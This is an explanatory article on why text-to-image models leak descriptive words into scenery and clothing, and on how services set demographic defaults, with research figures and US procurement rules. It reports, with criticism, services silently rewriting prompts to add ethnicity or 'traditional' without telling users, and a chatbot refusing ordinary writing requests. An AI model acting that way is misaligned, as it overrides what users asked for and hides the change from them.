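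Binding failure can't explain the robes, because the prompts described only one person, so there was no one else's description to misapply. The researchers chose these examples because they were striking, so the pictures don't show how common the robes were. The study also includes pictures from Kalaido, an Indian generator, that show Indian men and women doing various things without exotic costumes, so the association doesn't seem inevitable.

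The park in OpenAI's example is probably an association too, since the prompt described only one person. The violinist is harder to classify. The prompt didn't specify her ethnicity, and people who appear together in photographs often look alike, so the model could have drawn her as Asian even if it had applied "Asian" only to the guitarist. A better test would describe her as "a white woman playing the violin". If she still came out Asian, that would be a binding failure. The contrast between "Asian" and "African" slightly favours an association, because a general failure to match words to people should affect both words.

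Adobe's software may have added "Asian" to the prompt "a wooden boat". If it did, the word could only describe the boat, so Firefly followed the altered prompt correctly and the mistake was adding the word.

### Cross-attention with numbers

Both faults can reach the picture through cross-attention. In full, it is

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each row of $Q$ is a list of $d$ numbers that reflects what one patch of the picture looks like so far. Each row of $K$ is a list of $d$ numbers for one word. Multiplying a patch's row by a word's row gives a score for how well they match, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from getting too large when $d$ is large. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so a patch's weights are all positive and add up to 1. $V$ holds the information each word contributes, and the patch receives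 a weighted mix of it.

Take the prompt "a Japanese man in a suit" and a patch that is turning into the man's jacket. The numbers below are invented, with $d = 4$, and leave out the small words:

| Word | Match with the patch | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Push towards a kimono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| suit | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.58 | 0 |
| man | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Japanese | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.21 | 1 |

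The last column stands for one of the many numbers in $V$. The jacket receives

$$0.58 \times 0 + 0.21 \times 0 + 0.21 \times 1 = 0.21$$

so it gets a moderate push towards a kimono from a word that the user meant for the man. The softmax never gives a word a weight of exactly zero, which means that every word affects every patch at least slightly. It also magnifies differences. If the score for "Japanese" rose from 1 to 2, its weight would double to 0.42.

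In this example, the weight of 0.21 measures how much "Japanese" influences the image beyond the man's face, and the 1 in the last column is the learned association. If the information attached to "Japanese" didn't include clothes, the same weight wouldn't change the jacket. Changing only the weights leaves the association in place wherever the word still has influence.

Real models repeat this calculation in many layers and at every step of noise removal. Guidance then exaggerates the prompt's effects, including the unwanted ones.

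### Words mix before the drawing starts

Correcting the weights wouldn't be enough, because an encoder like CLIP has already mixed the words together by adjusting its representation of each word based on the words before it.

Feng, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*. They separately encoded "a red apple" and "a green bag and a red apple" as numbers. The short prompt produced a red apple. They then ran the short prompt again from the same starting noise, but took the numbers for its words from the longer prompt. The new picture had a solid green region, although the model had received no numbers for "green" or "bag". The numbers for "red" already included some information about "green" from earlier in the longer prompt.

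If the same thing happened to the suit, its entry in the last column might rise from 0 to 0.2. The jacket's push towards a kimono would then be about 0.33. Even if a program cut the weight of "Japanese" to zero, "suit" would still contribute about 0.15.

Feng and colleagues also found that the weights themselves can apply a word to the wrong part of a picture. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the patches around the bear's mouth gave weight to "bird", and the bear ended up with something like a beak. In another case, the weights mattered less than the mixing of phrases during encoding. Given a prompt for a yellow kitchen with black and white floor tiles, Stable Diffusion tinted the tiles yellow. When the researchers encoded the two phrases separately, the tint disappeared, although the floor still gave a little weight to "yellow".

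This creates a trade-off for anyone who adds an ethnicity to a prompt. Shin and colleagues found that a qualifier works better at the front of the prompt, but with an encoder like CLIP, a word at the front affects how every later word is encoded. "In a stone village, a Black blacksmith" might therefore change the village less than "A Black blacksmith in a stone village". This seems worth trying on an older open model, though I know of no test of it with ethnicity words.

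Even then, the whole prompt can affect the village through end-of-text markers. CLIP always outputs 77 lists of numbers. For "A green bag and a red apple", the words take up seven, a start marker takes one, and copies of the end-of-text marker fill the remaining 69. Because these copies come after the last word, each contains information from the entire prompt. When Feng and colleagues kept only the copy nearest the text, the picture was poor but its general layout and subject survived. "Japanese" can therefore affect a patch of sky through an end marker, even if the patch gives hardly any weight to the word itself.

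Mun, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing*, tried blanking out these markers by replacing them with either zeros or the markers from an empty prompt. Both methods badly damaged the edited pictures, apparently because the model relies on the markers for a summary of the scene.

### How often words leak

Most measurements of attribute leakage use colours because they are easy to check. In *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues (2024) used prompts that named two objects, each with its own colour. Human raters judged that Stable Diffusion gave at least part of an object the colour meant for the other one 64.9% of the time. It drew both objects in the right colours only 20.7% of the time. Feng and colleagues had earlier found a rate of 19.2% on the same prompts with different raters, so the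 low success rate is at least reproducible.

DeepFloyd IF did worse on leakage, at 73.0%, although it got both objects right more often (35.6%). Instead of CLIP, it uses T5, a much larger encoder trained on text alone. So a better text encoder doesn't automatically prevent leakage, and the left-to-right mixing in CLIP can't be the only cause.

These simple prompts with coloured objects and animals are close to a worst case. In *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) measured the share of descriptive words that Stable Diffusion applied to something they didn't describe. It was 68.57% for the simple prompts, 27.20% for more natural sentences with at least two colour words, and 30.44% for a set that also included patterns and materials, such as "checkered" and "metal".

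Existing methods sometimes applied a word to something the prompt didn't mention. For "a spiky bowl and a green cat", they drew a spiky plant or a green background. This is the closest of the colour tests to what happened in OpenAI's park, but the raters' scores don't separate these errors from those where the word went to the other object in the prompt.

These percentages don't measure how often "Japanese" changes a picture of a park. An ethnicity word could have a smaller total effect than a colour word, because a colour can attach to almost any object and may be easier to misplace. It could also have a larger effect, because "Japanese" suggests buildings, clothes and gardens, while "red" suggests little scenery.

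*When Cars Have Stereotypes* is one of the few studies to measure ethnicity words. It scored how much the look of an object changes with the group named in the prompt, where a higher score means a bigger difference between groups:

| Group words in the prompt | Colour of the object | Colour of the background |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.730 | 0.475 |
| Ethnicity | 0.638 | 0.379 |
| Age | 0.445 | 0.289 |

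Ethnicity words changed the objects more than age words did, but less than gender words did. For all three kinds of word, the object's colour changed more than the background's. The scores don't show whether binding or association caused these changes, and can't be converted into a percentage of spoiled pictures.

The study also found that pictures from prompts that named no group most resembled those from prompts that named white, middle-aged or male people. Adding "white" to a prompt should therefore change the rest of the picture less than adding "Black" or "Asian". A service that added all three words equally often would cause more unexpected changes in scenery with "Black" and "Asian" than with "white".

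### Tracing a stray colour

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) shows where one of these leaks comes from inside FLUX.1 schnell, a fast open model that makes a picture in four steps. The researchers trained small networks to imitate parts of the model using *features*, patterns of activity that usually have a recognizable meaning. For example, one feature is active wherever the picture contains something red. The researchers could then calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one.

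For "a red apple and a blue cup", the researchers traced the contributions to the feature for blue. Most came from features connected with blue, but a few came from "red" and were 10 to 100 times weaker than the main ones. To test whether these stray contributions could affect the picture, the researchers amplified them in 16 prompts with a red and a blue object, using five random starting points for each. The blue object turned red in 25% of the pictures, and the surroundings turned red instead in 62.5%.

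This is good evidence that a stray signal for one object can recolour another object or the background. It doesn't show how often FLUX.1 makes this mistake on its own, because the researchers had to amplify the signal a lot to get these results. The stray features were also missing for some starting points, which would explain why the same prompt can cause the mistake in one picture and not in the next.

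Mazur and colleagues also measured when the prompt has its effect. In the first of the four steps, 89.9% of the contributions to the picture features they traced came from the text side of the model, compared with 5.4% in the last step. Suppressing the features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. A word like "Japanese" probably has most of its influence while the picture is still a blur, before the man is distinct from the park.

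### Keeping a word on its noun

Researchers have tried to fix leakage by cleaning the text, by correcting the attention weights, and by protecting regions of the picture.

Feng and colleagues tried to reduce the mixing between phrases when a prompt is encoded. Their program finds the noun phrases, encodes each one separately, and averages the results with the encoding of the whole prompt. If there are two phrases, a third of the average still comes from the whole prompt, where the phrases are mixed. Raters preferred the new pictures to Stable Diffusion's 42.2% of the time and Stable Diffusion's 35.6% of the time, after the researchers excluded the fifth of the pairs that looked most alike. When Trusca and colleagues tested the method for leakage, it barely helped (63.9%, compared with 64.9% for Stable Diffusion).

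Rassin and colleagues corrected the weights, in a method called SynGen. It uses a grammar program to pair each descriptive word with its noun. For every word there is a map of which patches give it weight, and SynGen tries to make the maps of paired words overlap and those of unrelated words separate. It does this by reducing

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(m,n)} D(A_m, A_n) - \sum_{(m,n)} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \frac{D(A_m, A_u) + D(A_n, A_u)}{2}$$

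where $A_m$ and $A_n$ are the maps for a descriptive word and its noun, $U$ contains the words outside their phrase, and $D$ measures how little two maps overlap. SynGen adjusts the unfinished picture in the first 25 of 50 steps. Stopping earlier left many mistakes, and continuing for longer blurred the picture.

The share of misapplied words fell from 68.57% to 23.81% on the simple colour prompts and from 27.20% to 14.37% on the natural sentences. Rassin and colleagues also asked raters to choose between SynGen and three other methods. No method won a majority for half of the natural sentences, so the pictures still had many faults.

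Trusca and colleagues combined both approaches. Their program makes a rough first attempt at the picture to find where each noun has its effect, then lets descriptive words act only there. It also encodes the phrases separately and drops the end markers. They added these fixes to several existing systems:

| System | Leakage before | Leakage after |
|---|---|---|
| Versatile Diffusion | 77.5% | 69.7% |
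| DeepFloyd IF (attention fix only) | 73.0% | 60.6% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 65.4% | 64.5% |
| Stable Diffusion | 64.9% | 56.8% |
| SynGen | 32.1% | 27.4% |

The paper's text gives the improvement for DeepFloyd IF as 2.5 points, but the figures in its table differ by 12.4 points. Most of the progress comes from SynGen, which halves Stable Diffusion's leakage without the newer fixes. The best combination still leaked more than a quarter of the time on these difficult prompts.

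SynGen could plausibly help with the violinist, because it would pair "Asian" with "man" and separate it from "woman" and "violin". It is less suited to the Alps in the office windows, because its formula compares only words in the prompt, and the prompt doesn't mention mountains.

Regional editing can deal with the mountain. Mun and colleagues start from an existing picture and use a segmentation program to outline the objects to be changed. They encode each object's description separately and apply it only inside that object's outline. After every step, they also copy the original background back in:

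$$\tilde{z} = m \odot z_{\text{original}} + (1 - m) \odot z_{\text{edited}}$$

Here $z$ is the compressed form of the picture that the model works on, and $m$ is 1 in the background and 0 in the objects. Copying the background stopped changes outside the outlines, but two edited objects could still affect each other. Separate descriptions and outlines kept the objects from affecting each other but didn't stop changes outside the outlines, so the method needs all three.

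On a test with 3,000 edits, the average squared error in the background was 0.0014, compared with 0.0340 for the best of the four older methods. Leakage between objects fell less, from 16.69 to 15.28 on a score based on CLIP. That score is also less trustworthy, because Trusca and colleagues found that CLIP picked the correct one of two captions with swapped descriptions only 63% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Mun and colleagues used only 20 original pictures, and their edits covered colours, materials and replacement objects, not ethnicity.

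### Why an association is harder to remove

All the methods that correct the weights assume that errors arise when a word acts on the wrong thing. But in "a Japanese man in a suit", "Japanese" does describe the man, and he is wearing the suit. Even if a program correctly confines the word to the man, the word can still make his jacket look more like a kimono.

An outline around the whole man has the same weakness, because it protects the park but not his clothes. An outline around just his face and hands would protect both if the original picture has the right suit.

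Mazur and colleagues tried to remove associations directly. FLUX.1 tends to draw stop signs, ladybugs and pomegranates red even when the prompt specifies another colour. For "a white stop sign", they found that features for "stop sign" pushed the picture towards red while features for "white" pushed against it, and the push towards red was often stronger. Across eight such prompts, the model drew the requested colour in 36.2% of 240 pictures. Suppressing the feature for red raised this to 56.2%, and also suppressing three features that linked the objects to red raised it to 82.1%.

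The stronger treatment destroyed the object in 13.8% of the pictures, or about 33. Thirty of those were blue strawberries, so the other seven prompts accounted for only about three. The researchers attribute this to redness being part of what makes a strawberry recognizable. This is mildly encouraging for clothes, because a kimono isn't part of what makes a man look Japanese, so it may be possible to suppress the kimono without changing how Japanese he looks. The study didn't test any ethnicity words, and the method needs access to the model's internals, which Firefly and ChatGPT don't give their users.

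Those users can only change the wording. *MiSCHiEF* (2026), a benchmark of closely matched pictures, required pictures in which a person's ethnicity was the only cultural clue. The prompts for these included the instruction that "the background and clothing must be completely neutral and generic". When a prompt also named a country, it specified clothes, buildings and landscape to match that country.

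That instruction is sensible, but naming the clothes and the place should work better, because "neutral" is hard to draw. To see why, suppose the prompt in the numerical example says "grey suit", and "grey" matches the jacket as well as "suit" does. The weights still have to add up to 1, so the weight of "Japanese" falls from 0.21 to 0.13, which weakens the push towards a kimono. A volunteer on Adobe's forum similarly advised the user in Japan who kept getting Edo-period clothes to be very descriptive of the people and what they are wearing.

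This doesn't always work on Firefly. The theatre owner who complained had already specified the city, and the Swiss user had specified a corporate setting. A service that adds a location after the user has finished typing can undo some of the user's careful wording.

### Do newer models leak less?

Newer models probably have fewer binding failures. They match their prompts much more often in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, although a picture could pass that check and still have the wrong scenery. However, in Mazur and colleagues' apple-and-cup example, FLUX.1 drew the cup blue until the researchers intervened. These studies didn't run Trusca and colleagues' prompts on current commercial models, so there is no recent figure to compare with 64.9%.

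Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* that words meant only as lettering still changed the rest of the scene in current models, including FLUX-2-dev and GPT-Image-2. Richard Zhang saw the reverse in 2022, when a word that OpenAI had probably meant for the person appeared on the sign.

Associations show less sign of progress. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* includes a larger set of 2,060 pictures from DALL·E 3 and Google's much newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview, covering 206 nationalities and five everyday activities. Of these pictures, 28.4% showed traditional dress. That figure combines the two models, so Gemini may have done better than DALL·E 3.

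Prompt rewriting was again part of the cause. One of the models often added "traditional" when it revised the prompt. The word appeared in 50.3% of the revised prompts for pictures with traditional dress and 16.6% of the others. When the revised prompt contains the word, an image model that follows its prompt more closely can't fix the problem, because it will still draw traditional clothes.

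## What the default should be: surveys, arguments and government rules

Even a model that applied every word of a prompt correctly would have to choose how a person looks when the prompt doesn't specify race. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's paper on its image model, notes that the details a prompt leaves out "must be made concrete" to get a good picture. Every service therefore has a default, even if it is just whatever the model learned from its training pictures.

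Take the prompt "a village blacksmith in a fantasy novel". It names no race, and unlike a German soldier in 1943, the blacksmith has no historical record to check. Here is roughly what each rule would produce:

| Rule | A hundred blacksmiths | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the training data | Mostly white from SANA and mostly Asian from Hunyuan, if they draw blacksmiths the way they draw people in general | Nobody chose the mix, and it changes with the model |
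| Match the world's population | About 11 white and 17 Black, with Asians the largest group | Ignores the story |
| Match the user's region | Mostly white for a user in Oslo, mostly Black for one in Lagos | Two readers of the same novel get different villages |
| Equal shares | 20 from each of five groups | Depends on who writes the list of groups |
| Follow the story's setting | Whoever fits the book, but probably a pale man with a beard if the software knows only that it is fantasy | Falls back on the habits of the genre when the prompt is short |
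| Ask the user | Whoever the user wants | An extra step for people who don't care |

The first two rules give very different results. Wei and colleagues measured the gap between each model's faces and the world's population with the total variation distance,

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

where $p_i$ is a racial group's share of the pictures and $q_i$ its share of the world's people. Leaving out Proteus, the most skewed of the eight models, the distances ran from 0.23 to 0.74. So to match the world's population, between 23 and 74 of every hundred faces would have to belong to a different group.

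Three of the rules (world population, region and equal shares) set the mix of people across many pictures, but a novelist usually wants one blacksmith who looks the same throughout the book. If the service also picks the baker and the innkeeper separately from the world's population, the villagers will look as if they come from all over the world. That might suit a trading port, but it's odd for a hamlet where everyone is supposed to be related.

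The rules can also be combined. In his post explaining Gemini's images of soldiers, Raghavan wanted a range of people for a dog walker, but accuracy for people in "particular cultural or historical contexts". This combination applies the setting rule when the prompt gives a setting and draws a mix of people when it doesn't. The blacksmith doesn't clearly fit either case. Friedrich and colleagues could base the expected answers in DivBench, such as an Indian maharaja, on sources like Wikipedia and Wikidata, but those sources don't describe the villagers in an unpublished novel.

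### Who gets left out

The best argument for adding variety is that the old default already favored white people. Someone in Lagos who asks for a doctor and gets a white man every time has to type an extra word that a user in Oslo doesn't. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) found that more than half of the people in Midjourney's and DALL·E 2's portraits were white at all five levels of a scale that groups occupations. It argues that image generators should help shape a fairer future instead of reflecting or exaggerating today's inequalities.

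A user in *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* made the same case by describing a feedback loop. When doctors in films, toys and advertisements are nearly always white men, people come to expect that, which discourages everyone else from becoming a doctor, and the next generation of pictures looks the same. The user thought better training data would eventually make adding words to prompts unnecessary, and called it "the least bad option" until then.

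Some experimental evidence supports the first half of this loop. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), Americans looked at six AI-generated faces, answered questions about each, and then estimated a figure for the whole group, such as the percentage of Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings. Varied faces reduced people's biases and uniform ones increased them. But the participants gave their estimates straight after seeing the pictures, so the effect could last only while the six examples are fresh in mind. The experiment also doesn't show whether such pictures affect who applies to medical school.

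One reply is that adding people to a picture doesn't mean they will like how they look in it. A generator that adds "Middle-Eastern" to prompts and draws a headscarf every time includes more Middle-Eastern people but repeats a stereotype. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) tries to measure whether people are shown as they would like, using models that score pictures by a particular community's preferences. With three disability communities, these scores agreed with members' own ratings significantly better than widely used measures did. Members of a community may not share a single taste, but counting faces alone would still miss stereotypes like the headscarf.

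### Fidelity to the request and to history

The opposing argument is that the user decides what goes in the picture, so drawing a different person from the one requested is a mistake. When the subject is historical, the mistake can also mislead other people who see the picture. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made this argument about Gemini. He could understand companies worrying about bias in "theoretical scenarios", but said many of the disputed pictures were about actual history. He also quoted Orwell on a regime that repaints every picture.

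This works very well for the founding fathers but less well for the blacksmith, who is a theoretical figure. If the user hasn't decided on the blacksmith's ethnicity, no picture can get it wrong. But the user may have had someone in mind without typing it, which is why people get annoyed.

Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* that even a historically inaccurate picture isn't always bad, since audiences loved *Hamilton*, a musical that cast people of color as the founding fathers. That's true, but the people who made *Hamilton* chose the casting, and the audience knew it. If someone asks Gemini for the founding fathers and it draws them as people of color without saying so, the user hasn't chosen that, and a pupil who finds the picture later may not realize that anyone did.

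### Telling the user

Disclosure is attractive because it doesn't require agreement on the right mix of people. The developer who started the thread about children making pizza mainly wanted OpenAI to disclose that it was adding ethnicities, so that customers could decide whether to use the service. Another user replied that customers can already look at the pictures and go elsewhere if they don't like them. That reply is weak because a picture of a South Asian blacksmith could have any of several causes, and a customer who sees it can't tell whether to change the prompt, switch off a setting or find another model.

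But disclosure alone doesn't give users control. Firefly's customers learned about the location rule from Adobe's staff but couldn't turn it off. Letting users read and edit the revised prompt before the picture is made would be much more useful than a general policy page.

Several research tools let the user choose. *DiffusionWorldViewer* (2023) has buttons for equal shares and for the US population's mix, or users can set their own. Its developers tried it with eighteen designers, scientists, artists and other users from ten countries. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) notes that some automatic fixes had caused controversy by overdoing diversity, and concludes that users need to manage it themselves. Most people probably won't change these settings, so the tools still need a default.

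### Sticking plaster

Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford also criticized adding words to prompts. When OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 in 2022, she told New Scientist that the change was "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased but left the social problem as it was. She argued for fixing the culture that produced the training data instead.

She was right about the model, at least. If a company adds "Black" to a prompt for a firefighter, that doesn't change what the model draws when the word is missing. But the company can't fix the culture, and it has to release something in the meantime. An article from the Australian Academy of the Humanities supports both points. It describes such fixes as "extremely brittle" but often the only ones available, because a large, ethically sourced set of diverse faces is hard to assemble and retraining is often impractical.

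Wachter's remark also isn't an argument for keeping the old default. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) points out that she later co-wrote a paper saying that people should ask for more diversity than current models often offer.

### Ideology or technical limits?

Thompson at first accused Google of timidity after Gemini's failure, but he changed his mind when people began posting the chatbot's written answers. It wouldn't promote meat or write an argument for fossil fuels, and it gave no clear answer on whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality had done more harm. Thompson argued that a timid company wouldn't express such opinions, which all leaned the same way. He blamed a culture at Google of feeling obliged to tell users what to believe, and wanted the people responsible removed, up to and including the chief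 executive, Sundar Pichai.

When Albergotti tested Adobe's Firefly, it made the same kinds of mistakes as Google's image generator, which he thought showed a technical shortcoming. Adobe is a more traditional company than Google, has never had much employee activism, and used very different training data. But the two companies had the technology in common, and he thought it had trouble distinguishing cases where its designers wanted variety from those where they wanted accuracy.

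Firefly is good evidence against blaming Google's culture alone. It is weaker evidence against blaming ideology in general, because two companies with different cultures can share an aim, and Albergotti himself traced the pictures to designers trying to avoid racist stereotypes. His better evidence is in an earlier article, *Google’s AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma* (Albergotti, 2024), which shows that a company's aims don't firmly control what its software draws. OpenAI had instructed DALL·E 3 to vary people's descent, yet it drew five white men when asked for orthopedic surgeons in discussion, and only white people when asked for golfers or a pickleball meetup.

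Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also denied any intent. According to Fortune (2024), he said the company didn't know why its model "leans left in many cases", and that people who tested rival text models deeply enough would find similar things. Brin had an interest in saying this, and he was talking about text rather than images.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Somebody at Google decided that the app should show a range of people, which was a choice about values, whether or not it was a good one. Applying that choice to Vikings was a failure to handle context. Technical limits explain why the model made this mistake, but not why Google launched it anyway, since the mistake was easy to find. The statistician Nate Silver, whom Thompson quotes, noted that requests for Vikings or professional hockey players are ordinary.

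Albergotti predicted that more capable models would come closer to solving the problem. Later results mostly support him, including GPT-4o's 97% on OpenAI's founding-fathers test and Llama 3's fairly good choices in DivBench. Better language understanding shouldn't have helped much if the companies' values were the whole explanation.

### What users say they want

The largest of these studies is about gender. Richter and colleagues recruited a sample of 719 Americans representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants estimated how many out of ten people in various roles were men or women, with questions about other statistics mixed in as distractors. Each participant then looked at eleven AI-generated pictures of ten people in one role, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and said which mix was appropriate.

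On average, people preferred a gender mix close to what they believed the real one was. Only 5% chose an even split when they thought the real one was uneven, compared with 26% who exactly matched their estimate. Another 14% wanted everyone to be the majority gender, apparently because they wanted typical examples. Men and women answered similarly, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes.

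The averages make this look tidier than it is. Adding up the paper's response patterns by role gives the following:

| Role | Matched own estimate | Wanted fewer of the majority gender | Wanted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 18% | 64% | 12% |
| Nurse | 26% | 50% | 18% |
| Terrorist | 24% | 39% | 32% |
| Kindergarten teacher | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| Thief | 26% | 30% | 31% |
| Firefighter | 32% | 28% | 37% |

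(The remaining participants thought the role was evenly split or got its majority gender wrong.)

Nearly two-thirds of those asked about CEOs wanted fewer men than they thought there were. They estimated that 80% of CEOs were men and preferred a share of about 66%. Many of the mismatches across all the roles were only ten points, the smallest possible step, and some participants may have forgotten their earlier answer. Forgetting could affect the results for every role, but it doesn't explain why the results for CEOs and firefighters differed so much. "Users want reality" is a fair summary of the answers about firefighters, but not of those about CEOs.

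The participants were also guessing at the real share of women among CEOs. Richter and colleagues put it at about 10% for the 500 largest American companies, half of what participants estimated for CEOs in general. A service that followed those statistics would draw fewer women as CEOs than its users believed existed, and far fewer than they wanted.

The study didn't test race, so it doesn't show which races a company's image generator should draw. If people treat race the same way, they would probably want the blacksmith to look like the ones they know from books and films, which favours matching the story's setting over showing each race equally often. Richter and colleagues warn that people's preferences don't determine what is ethical, and say that designers who depart from what users expect should be open about it.

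Shaw and colleagues came closer to testing unrequested changes of race. They asked 29 university students to build a collage of ten pictures on a subject such as "a Syrian refugee" or "the signing of the Declaration of Independence". Everyone began with a plain interface that sent the prompt straight to FLUX.1 schnell. They then tried to improve the collage with three others, in varying order:

- One silently rewrote the prompt, using leaked instructions said to come from DALL·E, to give each person a descent and gender.
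- Another suggested more detailed prompts for the user to choose from and edit.
- The last searched Wikipedia for controversies about the subject and offered unexpected interpretations, with reasons, before drawing anything.

Students felt significantly less in control with the silent rewriting than with the plain interface. They also swapped in an average of 1.7 new pictures, compared with 2.9 and 3.1 with the two interfaces that offered choices. One student said the racially diverse pictures of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked as if "modern people were slapped into the wrong time period".

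The rewriting didn't lead students to value variety more. They gave diversity as a reason for 28% of the pictures they added with it, slightly less often than with the plain interface. With the Wikipedia interface, they gave that reason for 48%. One student had pictured only the American signers, but after the software brought up Haiti's declaration of independence, the student realized that many countries have one.

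The two interfaces that offered choices got similar ratings for control, although only one of them raised political questions, so people probably liked being able to choose. The study was small, with 29 students all recruited through a university, and a collage meant to cover every aspect of a subject invites more variety than one picture of a blacksmith. Still, large majorities rated both interfaces above silent rewriting for control, 86% for the Wikipedia interface and 92% for the one that suggested prompts.

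People may also judge the same picture differently depending on who they think made it. Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, ran an experiment with 495 participants. Pictures of college students seemed less biased to people who were told that AI had made them. The AI label didn't have this effect for pictures of older people, and it increased moral outrage at them. The experiment compared pictures of different age groups, so it can't predict how people would react to an elf whose appearance they didn't expect, but it suggests that people may not have a single attitude to AI pictures.

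### The American order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its first example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of "the Pope, the Founding Fathers, and Vikings" in pictures. The order blames training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy, a position close to Thompson's.

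The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers don't intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order applies to companies only through their contracts with agencies. It doesn't regulate what they offer to the public, and Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate that.

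The order probably doesn't cover the kind of model that drew the Vikings, because it defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses", and an image model generates pictures. But if an agency buys a chatbot that also draws, the order could plausibly apply to the language model that rewrites the prompt, since that model generates text.

The order also doesn't set a default for the blacksmith. Its introduction lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" as a fault, which seems to rule out equal shares or world-population weights. But the neutrality principle covers only intentional judgments, so a model that draws nearly everyone white because of its training pictures would apparently comply. A company that adjusted the mix could argue that showing users the revised prompt was enough, since the order lets sellers meet the principle by disclosing information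 such as their system prompt.

### From the order to the contracts

The White House budget office issued the detailed guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable. Agencies must at least ask the seller for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests.

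For image generators bought separately, agencies need only use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request. The minimum documents would reveal little about how the generators depict people. OpenAI's two system cards for its 2026 image models would seem to satisfy the request for a card, but they have no figures on whom the models draw. To learn how a service rewrites prompts, an agency would have to use the optional part of the guidance.

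The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance doesn't prohibit any particular model and only requires information from the seller. Hickok (2026) criticized it in Lawfare for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts too little scrutiny. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also doesn't require agencies to apply the principles to models under free, open-source licences. It will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

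The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its buyers in May 2026. That autumn, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued a contract clause with softer wording. The clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

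The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time, and a contractor must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. The clause took effect on October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it covers chatbots, assistants and similar products that handle government data and have a language model as a material feature. It could therefore apply to a chatbot that draws pictures, but probably not to an image model on its own.

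The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. In an October 20 memo, it called compliance mandatory and gave contracting staff templates for applying the principles, which they can adapt to the risk of each purchase, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

A federal museum buying a chatbot to illustrate the signing of the Constitution could therefore ask how it rewrites prompts and make the answer a condition of the contract. None of these documents gives the novelist with the blacksmith the same right.
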